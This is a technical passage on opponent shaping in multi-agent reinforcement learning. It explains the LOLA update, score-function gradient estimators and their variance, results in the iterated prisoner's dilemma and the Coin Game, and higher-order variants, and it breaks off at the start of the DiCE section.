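# Gradient Estimation and Policy Parameterization in Opponent Shaping

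## Learning agents that shape each other

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A shaping agent chooses its own learning update based on how it will affect another agent's learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave the idea its present form in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, with an algorithm called LOLA. They call any other agent an "opponent", whether or not it is a rival, and the term is still used.

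Most reinforcement learning treats everything outside the learner as a fixed environment, but another learner's behaviour depends on what it has experienced. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) sorts the methods that exploit this dependence into two groups. One group includes the opponent's next learning step in the agent's objective and differentiates through it. In the other, a slow learner plays through many updates of a fast one and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning how to influence those updates. LOLA and its direct descendants take the first approach, which introduces mathematical difficulties.

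### Policies, returns and the naive learner

A policy gives each action a probability in each state of the game. The parameters $\theta$, a vector of numbers, determine those probabilities. For a choice between two actions, a single number is enough. The agent cooperates with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is one half when $\theta = 0$ and close to 1 when $\theta$ is large. If the policy is a neural network, the parameters are its weights.

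The return is the sum of an agent's rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Foerster and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.96$ in the two games described below, so a reward of −1 in every round adds up to a discounted return of −25. Researchers often multiply the return by $1-\gamma$ to make results easier to read, which turns −25 back into −1 per round.

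Write $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for the return that agent 1 can expect. It depends on both agents' parameters, since both act. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1$ lists how fast $V^1$ rises as each of agent 1's own parameters rises, and a gradient step moves the parameters a short way in that direction:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

where $\delta$ is the step size. An agent that does this and nothing more is a naive learner. It takes $\theta^2$ as given at every step, even though agent 2 is making a step of its own at the same moment.

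### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

This game is a dilemma because of how its payoffs are ordered. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the outcomes for a player, from highest payoff to lowest, as exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being exploited. For the repeated game, it adds that two rounds of mutual cooperation must yield more than one round of exploiting plus one of being exploited; here the totals are −2 and −3. With these payoffs, defecting instead of cooperating raises a player's own payoff by exactly 1 and lowers the other player's by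 exactly 2, whatever the other player does.

In the iterated game, the players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. Foerster and colleagues let each player remember only the previous round, so five probabilities define a policy: the chance of cooperating in the opening round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, the best-known policy of this kind, opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. The table below shows it beside constant defection, with the player's own last move listed first in the column headings. The bottom row shows the average policy that naive learners reached in experiments by Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which used payoffs equivalent to those above.

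| Probability of cooperating | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive learners (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The five-number form has a practical advantage: it makes the expected return computable without playing a single round. Two policies together fix a 4×4 matrix $P$ of probabilities for moving from one joint outcome to the next, and a vector $\mathbf{p}_0$ of probabilities for the opening outcome. If $\mathbf{r}^1$ lists agent 1's four payoffs, then

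$$V^1 = \mathbf{p}_0^{\top}(I-\gamma P)^{-1}\mathbf{r}^1 .$$

This formula can be differentiated any number of times, so experiments on the iterated prisoner's dilemma can use exact gradients. With exact gradients, sampling noise cannot cause any remaining failure.

Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation because its partner does better by always cooperating than by always defecting or alternating between the two. At $\gamma = 0.96$, a partner who always cooperates gets a discounted total of −25. One who always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a total of −48, and one who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets about −36.7. Always cooperating beats both alternatives for any $\gamma$ above one half.

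Foerster and colleagues count a pair of tit-for-tat players among the game's Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, disagree because they hold that the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. The payoffs support Foerster and colleagues on the ordinary definition, since tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both earn −25 against tit-for-tat. The objection does hold once players make mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average −1.5 per round, while an unconditional cooperator would restore mutual cooperation at −1 per round. Policies in training are probabilistic, so they often make such mistakes.

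In 50 training runs with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners ended at an average of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 of constant defection. The payoffs explain why. Let $\Delta$ be how much more likely the opponent is to cooperate after the learner has cooperated than after it has defected. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and, counting only the next round, raises it by $2\gamma\Delta$. The learner therefore gains only if $\Delta$ exceeds $1/(2\gamma)$, or about 0.52. $\Delta$ is 1 for tit-for-tat, but near zero for policies that start with roughly a 50% chance of cooperating in every state. From such a start, each learner's gradient points towards defection, and as both follow it, they never develop the reciprocity that might have rewarded cooperation. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues report that naive learning can find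 tit-for-tat from a start close enough to it, but never did so from near-random policies.

The result has held up in newer systems, with a qualification. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that naive multi-agent training drives language models from several families towards greedy policies. Weis and colleagues likewise found mutual defection when they trained sequence models (networks that read the whole history of a game) only against one another. But when half of each agent's games were against random five-number policies, the same kind of independent training produced cooperation. Telling the agents whom they faced brought defection back. So naive learning does not lead to defection in every population, and the claim that it fails is safest for two naive learners that start near-random and play only each other.

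### The Coin Game

Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced the Coin Game to study the same dilemma when cooperation takes more than one move. Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player scores 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. As in the prisoner's dilemma above, a player can gain 1 by making the other lose 2, but here players have to move towards or away from a coin to defect or cooperate.

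If two equally fast players greedily chase every coin and both colours are equally common, each earns zero on average. Red collects half of the coins, which gains it an expected 1/2 point per coin collected in the game. Blue collects the other half, and half of those are red, each of which takes 2 points from red. Red therefore loses an expected $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times 2 = \tfrac12$ point per coin, which cancels its gain. If each player takes only its own colour, each gains an average of 1/2 point per coin.

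Lerer and Peysakhovich's measurements come out close to this. Policies that they trained selfishly learned to take every coin and averaged 2 points per game against each other, while policies trained on the sum of both players' scores averaged 68. The cooperative policies were easy to exploit, since a partner did 41 points better by defecting against them than by cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich then built a tit-for-tat policy by hand. It tracks how much the partner has gained by defecting and, once the gain passes a threshold, defects for long enough to cancel it. Against this policy, the partner did 33 points better by cooperating. A new selfish learner trained against the hand-built policy learned to cooperate, while one trained against the pure cooperator learned to exploit it. One agent's behavior can clearly influence what another learns, but Lerer and Peysakhovich designed that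 behavior themselves, whereas opponent shaping tries to find it with a learning rule.

Coin Game scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different versions of the game. The original grid was 5×5. Zhao and colleagues use a 3×3 grid with one coin at a time, in alternating colours, where full cooperation earns at most 1/3 of a point per step. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library of multi-agent environments, replaces each coin with another of the same colour. Agents that ignore colour score zero in all of these versions. Zhao and colleagues also found that the original LOLA code awarded every tie to the red player, a bug that they believe makes the original Coin Game results irreproducible.

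### Estimating a gradient from play

The Coin Game with neural-network policies has no formula like the one for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so an agent has to estimate the gradient from recorded play. The standard method is the score-function estimator, also called the likelihood-ratio method or REINFORCE, which can be derived by considering a single action.

Let an agent cooperate with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and receive reward $r_C$ or $r_D$. Its expected reward is $J = p\,r_C + (1-p)\,r_D$, and since $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$, the true gradient is

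$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(r_C - r_D).$$

An agent that has taken one action has seen only one of the two rewards, so it cannot compute this difference. It does know its own policy, and hence the score function, the gradient of the log-probability of the action it took: $1-p$ after cooperating and $-p$ after defecting. The estimator multiplies the observed reward by the score. Averaged over both actions, that gives

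$$p\cdot r_C(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot r_D(-p) = p(1-p)(r_C-r_D),$$

which is the true gradient. The same argument works for any distribution that changes smoothly with its parameters, as Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, show in their survey of these methods. It never asks for a derivative of the reward, so the game itself can be a black box.

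Suppose the opponent defects, so that $r_C = -3$ and $r_D = -2$, and that $p = 1/2$. The true gradient is then −0.25. The estimate from a single play is −1.5 if the agent cooperates and +1 if it defects. These average to −0.25, but both are far from it, and the second has the wrong sign.

Bias is the gap between an estimator's average and the true value, and here it is zero. Variance is the average squared distance of single estimates from their average. Here it is 1.56, so the typical error is 1.25, five times the size of the gradient. Averaging over n independent plays divides this error by √n, so cutting it to a tenth of the gradient takes 2,500 plays for one parameter and one action. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games.

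Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward can also reduce the variance, and it takes less computation. The score averages to zero, because $p(1-p) + (1-p)(-p) = 0$, so subtracting any constant leaves the estimator's average unchanged. With the average reward, −2.5, as the baseline, the rewards become −0.5 and +0.5, and both actions give an estimate of exactly −0.25, so the variance is zero. This happens only because $p = 1/2$; at $p = 0.9$, using the average reward as the baseline cuts the variance from about 0.40 to 0.06.

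Using the batch's average reward as a baseline biases the gradient estimate if the average includes the play being corrected. Each play's reward is then partly subtracted from itself, so with $N$ plays the expected estimate is only $(N-1)/N$ of the true gradient. If the true gradient is −0.25, ten plays give an expected estimate of −0.225. With a single play the estimate is always zero, which has no variance but is useless, so estimators should be compared on bias as well as variance.

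In a longer game the agent adds up one such term per move. For each move, it subtracts a baseline from the discounted rewards that follow and multiplies the result by the move's score. It leaves out earlier rewards because the move cannot affect them. The baseline depends on the state and is usually predicted by a second network trained for the purpose. Longer games make the baseline more necessary. For example, an agent that flips a coin in every round against a constant defector has an expected return of −62.5 at $\gamma = 0.96$. Without a baseline, the estimate for its opening move is either roughly −31 or +31, although the true derivative is still −0.25.

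### What a shaping agent must know

A naive learner needs only an estimate of its own gradient, but a shaping agent also needs two quantities that concern the opponent.

A shaping agent must know how its opponent's next step would change the agent's own return. This is simple in the prisoner's dilemma, because the agent gains 2 points in each round that the opponent cooperates instead of defecting.

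The shaping agent also needs to account for how its own parameters change the opponent's next step. If $\Delta$ is now the margin of the shaping agent's policy, a naive opponent gains about $2\gamma\Delta - 1$ from cooperating. Raising $\Delta$ by 0.1 increases the opponent's incentive to cooperate by 0.19, and its gradient step shifts accordingly. That step is already a derivative with respect to the opponent's parameters, so differentiating it with respect to the shaping agent's parameters gives a mixed second derivative, $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$. For two policies with five parameters each, it has 25 entries. The shaping agent can influence what the opponent learns only because the game is repeated and the players remember earlier moves. In a single round, every entry would be zero, because defecting gains the opponent exactly 1 whatever the shaping agent does.

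LOLA combines these quantities into one update. Whether this works outside small games with exact formulas depends on whether an agent can estimate the quantities from play and whether the result changes with the policy's parameterization. Estimation may be difficult, since even a first derivative for a single coin flip came with an error five times its size. Parameterization affects even an exact gradient step. If two agents each cooperate with probability 0.9 in the one-round game above, but one stores that probability directly and the other stores $\theta$, then after one exact step of size 0.1 the first cooperates with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.899.

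## 2017 to 2018: the LOLA update and its first sampled estimate

A naive learner improves its return against the opponent as the opponent plays now. A LOLA agent improves the return it expects after the opponent's next learning step, which Foerster and colleagues write as

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The predicted change $\Delta\theta^2$, called the look-ahead step, is the step a naive learner would take. The look-ahead rate $\eta$ is the step size that agent 1 assumes for its opponent. To compute the look-ahead step, agent 1 must see the opponent's rewards and know its parameters, though Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that infers the parameters from observed play. The step depends on $\theta^1$ because what the opponent learns depends on how agent 1 plays.

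### Deriving the update

If the look-ahead step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1 = V^1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1 .$$

Everything on the right is evaluated at the current parameters. The added product is positive when the opponent's own learning happens to move it in a direction that helps agent 1. Both gradients in the product depend on $\theta^1$, so differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ produces two new terms:

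$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1}_{\text{shaping term}}+\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2}_{\text{dropped term}}$$

Each matrix here has a row for every parameter of agent 1 and a column for every parameter of agent 2. The shaping term weights the effect of agent 1's parameters on the opponent's step by how much that effect benefits agent 1. The dropped term adjusts agent 1's own gradient to the parameters the opponent is expected to have after its step, but doesn't account for agent 1's influence on that step.

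Foerster and colleagues leave this adjustment out. They treat $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ as a constant when they differentiate, on the ground that LOLA is about shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and they leave the effect of including it to future work. Their rule is therefore

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1 .$$

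A prisoner's dilemma of two rounds is small enough to work through by hand. In round one the shaping agent cooperates, and the opponent cooperates with probability $q$. In round two the opponent defects, and the shaping agent cooperates with probability $a$ if the opponent cooperated in round one and with probability $b$ if it defected. With the payoffs used earlier, and leaving out constants,

$$V^1=2q-\gamma\,[qa+(1-q)b],\qquad V^2=-q+2\gamma\,[qa+(1-q)b].$$

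Let the three probabilities be the parameters themselves, all starting at one half, with $\gamma=0.96$. The gradient for the shaping agent then has these parts:

| | for $a$ (after cooperation) | for $b$ (after defection) |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Shaping term | +3.84η | −3.84η |
| Dropped term | +0.96η | −0.96η |

A naive learner lowers both probabilities and ends up defecting whatever the opponent did. LOLA also lowers $b$, but it raises $a$ when $\eta$ exceeds 0.125, which moves it towards tit-for-tat ($a=1$, $b=0$). Below that rate, the benefit of shaping is too small to make up for the reward lost by cooperating, so LOLA also learns to defect.

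Including the dropped term would have helped here by lowering the threshold to 0.1. The opponent is about to cooperate less often, so a policy of rewarding cooperation will sacrifice less payoff than it does now.

### Taylor LOLA and direct LOLA

With an exact formula for the return, an agent can skip the expansion and differentiate the return after the step directly. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),$$

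where the gradients of $V^1$ treat their two arguments as separate. This looks like the published rule, except that both gradients of $V^1$ are now taken at the point the opponent will have reached. If the Taylor version keeps the dropped term, it differs from the direct version only by amounts of order $\eta^2$. In the two-round game they agree exactly, because $V^1$ is linear in $q$.

The expansion is useful when an agent learns from recorded play. Foerster and colleagues assume that agents can find values and gradients only at the current parameters. The direct version needs gradients at a policy that the opponent has not yet played, so the agent would have to simulate new games against the predicted opponent. *LOQA* (2024), an opponent-shaping method, likewise explains that LOLA uses the expansion because the return after the step is hard to differentiate.

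Researchers use the name LOLA for all of these rules. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, restore the dropped term and note that the version of LOLA built on DiCE, a later estimator, also contains it. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) still gives the rule without the term. Researchers also use "exact" in two confusingly different ways. Foerster and colleagues use it for the Taylor rule computed with exact derivatives, while Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, use "exact LOLA" for the direct version.

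A game from Letcher and colleagues separates the rules. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push their pedals with forces $x$ and $y$. Each likes to pedal forward, but both lose when their forces do not cancel. Written as returns, the game is

$$V^1=2x-(x+y)^2,\qquad V^2=2y-(x+y)^2.$$

Naive learners stop wherever $x+y=1$. At such a point LOLA's shaping term is still positive for both riders, since pushing harder would teach a naive partner to ease off. Neither partner is naive, so both push harder and both lose. Setting each update to zero with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 gives the following resting points:

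| Rule used by both riders | $x+y$ at rest | Return to each if they push equally |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1 | 0 |
| Dropped term only, no shaping term | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA as published | 1.25 | −0.31 |
| Taylor LOLA with the dropped term restored | 1.33 | −0.44 |
| Direct LOLA | 1.31 | −0.41 |

The three LOLA rules give results that are much closer to each other than to the naive result. Letcher and colleagues prove that in this game, LOLA with the dropped term restored can settle only at outcomes that are worse for both agents, whatever the rate. They call this behaviour "arrogant".

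Letcher and colleagues also tested LookAhead, a rule Zhang and Lesser had used in 2010, which keeps the dropped term and omits the shaping term. LookAhead converges reliably, but its agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They therefore built a rule that scales down the shaping term when it would pull against LookAhead or when the agents are close to a resting point. This rule learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA. These tests used exact derivatives, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference. The shaping term produces the cooperation and also causes the failure on the tandem.

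Whether an agent uses a Taylor expansion or differentiates directly has mattered less in practice. Willi and colleagues found that the two versions learned differently in only one game, Chicken, where two players do best to swerve and suffer badly if they crash. At high look-ahead rates, agents using Taylor LOLA crashed, while agents using direct LOLA swerved. A linear approximation is poor over a long step, so one would expect a difference to show at high rates.

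### Estimating the mixed second derivative from play

Without a formula for the return, the agent must estimate the matrix $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ from recorded games. Foerster and colleagues start from the probability of a whole game $\tau$, with states $s_l$ and actions $u^1_l$ and $u^2_l$:

$$P(\tau)=E(\tau)\prod_{l=0}^{T}\pi^1(u^1_l|s_l)\prod_{l=0}^{T}\pi^2(u^2_l|s_l).$$

$E(\tau)$ collects the environment's probabilities, such as those for where a coin appears, and $\pi^a$ is the policy of agent $a$. The agents draw their actions independently given the state, so $\theta^1$ appears only in the first product and $\theta^2$ only in the second.

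Differentiating $P$ with respect to $\theta^2$ multiplies it by the sum of agent 2's scores, which do not contain $\theta^1$. Differentiating again, now with respect to $\theta^1$, simply multiplies the result by the sum of agent 1's scores:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}P(\tau)=P(\tau)\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{T}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(u^1_l|s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{T}\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(u^2_l|s_l)\Big)^{\top}.$$

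Because the agents are independent, the second derivative does not act on the scores. If both derivatives were with respect to the same agent's parameters, it would also act on the scores and add another term.

Multiplying by agent 2's return and averaging over games gives an estimator. As in the first-order estimator, each reward needs only the scores up to its own time, and leaving out the later ones reduces the noise:

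$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^2_t\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{t}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(u^1_l|s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{t}\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(u^2_l|s_l)\Big)^{\top}\right]$$

The appendix to LOLA works this out for agent 1's return, which gives the matrix in the dropped term. Replacing agent 1's rewards with agent 2's gives the matrix in the shaping term.

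In the two-round game, the entry for $a$ and $q$ is $2\gamma=1.92$. When the probabilities are one half, each score is +2 after cooperation and −2 after defection. A game contributes to this entry only if the opponent cooperates in round one, because otherwise the shaping agent never uses $a$. If the shaping agent then cooperates, the opponent's second reward is 0 and so is the estimate. If the shaping agent defects, the reward is −2 and the estimate is $0.96\times(-2)\times(-2)\times 2=7.68$. This happens in a quarter of games, which gives the correct average of 1.92. The typical error of a single game is 3.3. If the estimator multiplied the whole return by all the scores, the first reward would add only noise, and the typical error would be 5.9.

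An agent with a neural network can avoid storing the matrix, whose number of entries is the product of the two parameter counts, by first multiplying $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ by the opponent's summed scores. This gives one number for each time step, which is large when making the opponent's recent actions more likely would increase $V^1$. Agent 1 multiplies this number by the opponent's reward and weights its own scores by the result. It therefore comes to favour actions that preceded a reward for the opponent's helpful behaviour.

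### Bias from using the same games twice

Foerster and colleagues note that their estimate of the matrix is exact in expectation. But the shaping term multiplies this matrix by $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$, which the agent must also estimate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated. Estimates from the same games share sampling noise, so their product can be biased.

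In the two-round game, the true value of $\partial V^1/\partial q$ is 2, so the product for $a$ should be $2\times1.92=3.84$. The matrix estimate is nonzero only when the opponent cooperates and the shaping agent then defects. The shaping agent's return in that case is $-1-0.96\times2=-2.92$, and multiplying it by the opponent's score of 2 gives a gradient estimate of −5.84. The product is then $-5.84\times7.68=-44.9$, and this happens in a quarter of games, so the average product is −11.2. If an agent computed the shaping term from one game at a time, the term would have the wrong sign on average, even though each of its two estimates is unbiased.

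If the agent first averages each factor over a batch of $N$ games and then multiplies, the expected result is

$$3.84-\frac{15.05}{N}.$$

Ten games give 2.33. With 4,000 games the error is about 0.1%, though the constant 15.05 is specific to this game and could be much larger in a longer one. Estimating the factors from two separate batches removes this bias but leaves fewer games for each factor.

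Foerster and colleagues do not mention separate batches in the paper or in the README of their released code. They describe agents that play a batch of parallel games with fixed policies and then learn from it, which suggests that both factors came from the same data. This bias was probably minor in the iterated games, where they used a batch size of 4,000, but it would matter more with small batches.

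### Why longer games are noisier

Noise is the larger difficulty, and it grows with the length of the game. Suppose that each agent has one parameter, that all scores are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and that every reward is 1. In a first-order gradient, the reward at step $t$, counting from 1, multiplies a sum of $t$ scores. That sum has variance $t$. In the mixed second derivative, the same reward multiplies two independent sums of $t$ scores, and the variance of their product is

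$$t\times t=t^2 .$$

At step 100, the variance is 100 for the first-order gradient estimate and 10,000 for the mixed derivative estimate. The rewards in this example never change, so both true derivatives are zero and any nonzero estimate is noise.

Successive terms also share most of their scores, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. Without discounting, the variance of the total over $T$ steps is about $T^3/3$ for the first-order gradient and $T^4/6$ for the mixed derivative. Doubling the length of a game multiplies the first by eight and the second by sixteen. Discounting limits the growth, because late rewards count for little. In an endless game the mixed derivative has

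$$\frac{1+\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

times the variance of the first-order gradient. The ratio is about 25 at $\gamma=0.96$ and about 10 at $\gamma=0.9$. A high discount factor makes reciprocity worth learning, since it gives weight to what the opponent does later, but it also makes the shaping term harder to estimate.

In practice, rewards vary and are not independent of the scores that precede them. But the payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma all lie between −3 and 0 and average −1.5 when both players choose at random, so they contain a large constant part that behaves as in the example. The natural remedy is to subtract a baseline. The published first-order gradient does this, but the formula for the mixed derivative does not, and methods for adding a baseline to it came later. Each new derivative also needed its own derivation, which *DiCE* (2018) calls "laborious, error prone".

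### Results in the iterated games

Foerster and colleagues compared exact and sampled derivatives in two repeated games, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, with 50 training runs for each pairing. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ. The game's only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across runs.

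| Both agents use | Tit-for-tat, prisoner's dilemma | Return per round, prisoner's dilemma | Equilibrium play, matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) | 0.0% |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) | 98.8% |
| Naive learning, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) | 13.2% |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) | 93.2% |

Foerster and colleagues describe the tit-for-tat percentages as the probability that agents play tit-for-tat, but do not explain the calculation. The measure evidently gives credit for partial resemblance, because it cannot be the share of runs that ended in tit-for-tat. If a fifth of the sampled naive runs had ended that way, those runs would have earned about −1 per round and raised the average to about −1.8, but the table shows −1.98 with no spread. Constant defection agrees with tit-for-tat after some outcomes, so the 81.0% and 66.4%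 are best read against a floor of about 20%.

The returns are easier to interpret. Full cooperation earns −1, so exact LOLA closed 94% of the gap between naive learning and full cooperation, and sampled LOLA closed 83%. The difference between them, 0.11 per round, is about twice its standard error. Sampling seems to have weakened the effect without eliminating it, at least with five parameters per agent and 4,000 games per update. The estimator may not be the only difference between the runs, because Foerster and colleagues give a policy step size of 0.005 for the sampled runs and 0.5 for another set of experiments with exact derivatives, and they do not report the look-ahead rate.

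Cooperation between LOLA agents depends on the look-ahead rate, which the experimenter chooses, even when the derivatives are exact. Willi and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with exact derivatives and found that every method they tried, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection when the rate was low. In the two-round game, LOLA likewise raises $a$ only when the rate is above a threshold.

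In matching pennies, naive learners kept moving between nearly deterministic strategies, each of which the other player could exploit. LOLA agents settled near the equilibrium. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that deviating from the equilibrium to exploit its opponent would increase its immediate reward but leave it vulnerable to the opponent's next learning step. They used a discount factor of 0.9 in this game because it made learning more stable.

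They also entered exact LOLA in a tournament against four older learning algorithms, including a naive Q-learner (which learns the value of each action and picks the best) and a method that learns faster when it is losing. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. The prisoner's dilemma result shows that LOLA can do well against learners that do not update by the gradient step it assumes.

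### Higher-order LOLA

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. A second-order LOLA agent instead assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA. The opponent's predicted step then already contains a second derivative, so differentiating through it requires third derivatives. Foerster and colleagues note that these are typically hard to estimate from play because of their high variance. This agrees with the reasoning above, since the variance of a product of three sums of scores grows roughly as $t^3$.

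They therefore tested second-order LOLA only in the prisoner's dilemma with exact values. Each cell gives the average return per round, first for the agent named on the left and then for its opponent.

| | Naive opponent | LOLA opponent | Second-order LOLA opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

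An agent gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the two its opponent uses. Switching again to second-order LOLA lowers its payoff, from −1.04 to −1.17 against a LOLA agent and from −1.28 to −1.46 against a naive learner. The payoff falls against the LOLA agent even though second-order LOLA correctly assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. Foerster and colleagues take these results as encouraging evidence against an arms race of ever higher orders, but they did not test two second-order agents against each other, and they say that a proof is beyond the paper's scope.

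Willi and colleagues asked what happens if the orders continue without limit. Each order computes its update against the update of the order below, starting from naive learning. If the sequence settles down, two agents at the limit predict each other correctly. It does not always settle. On the tandem with a look-ahead rate of 1, the update of order $n$ is

$$2^{n+2}-2(1+x+y),$$

so at a point where naive learners would rest, successive orders push by 0, 4, 12 and 28. At a rate of 0.1, by contrast, the mismatch between predicted and actual updates shrinks from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to about two millionths at the sixth order.

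Their own method, COLA, avoids the sequence by training two neural networks to output updates that correctly predict each other, which requires only second derivatives. In the prisoner's dilemma at a high look-ahead rate, COLA found policies with close to the best total payoff, similar to tit-for-tat but noisier. Letcher had suspected that LOLA agents push past the resting points in the tandem game because they misjudge each other, but Willi and colleagues proved that agents that predict each other correctly can also fail to stay there. The learning rule causes this failure, so a better estimator would not remove it.

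### The Coin Game

The Coin Game was the first test of sampled LOLA with neural networks. Each agent's network had two convolutional layers to process the grid and a recurrent layer of 32 units to store information about earlier moves. The agents could read each other's parameters. Over ten training runs, naive learners collected coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour.

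That figure corresponds to a little more than half of the possible gain. Under the game's scoring, if a fraction $f$ of the coins goes to the matching player, the two players together earn $2f-1$ per coin, which is 0 at 50%, 0.6 at 80%, and 1 at full cooperation. No exact version of LOLA exists for this game, so nobody can tell from the result how much of the remaining 0.4 was lost because of the estimator and how much the rule itself would have missed. The tie-breaking bug in the original code makes the figure even less certain.

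In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained LOLA agents in the Coin Game using the official code, which they had changed somewhat to make it more stable. The agents cooperated even with partners from separate training runs. The researchers also removed the critic, the network that supplies the baseline, because it "had no effect in practice". If the critic also had no effect in the original experiments, those agents learned without the variance reduction that Foerster and colleagues describe.

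Stastny and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the most cooperative results. For the Coin Game, they chose 40-step games, a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.96, and about two million training games. By the formula above, the lower discount factor alone cuts the extra variance of the mixed derivative from about 25 times that of a first-order gradient to about 10 times.

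## 2018: DiCE, an objective that can be differentiated repeatedly

Foerster and colleagues derived their estimator of the mixed second derivative by hand. Researchers rarely do this for first derivatives, because deep-learning libraries offer automatic differentiation. The library records every operation that leads from the parameters to an output, then applies the chain rule along that record. This does not produce LOLA's shaping term when the opponent's learning step is computed from the ordinary policy-gradient estimate, because differentiating that estimated step with respect to $\theta^1$ always returns zero.

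### How ordinary code loses the shaping term

From one recorded game, a naive opponent without a baseline estimates its gradient as

$$\hat g^2=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(u^2_t|s_t)\sum_{l=t}^{T}\gamma^l\,\hat r^2_l ,$$

where a hat marks a number recorded during play. Once the game is over, the states, actions and rewards are constants, and the only parameters left in the expression are the opponent's own. Agent 1's policy did affect what the opponent earned, but it did so through random draws. The library has no operation on record that connects $\theta^1$ to the rewards.

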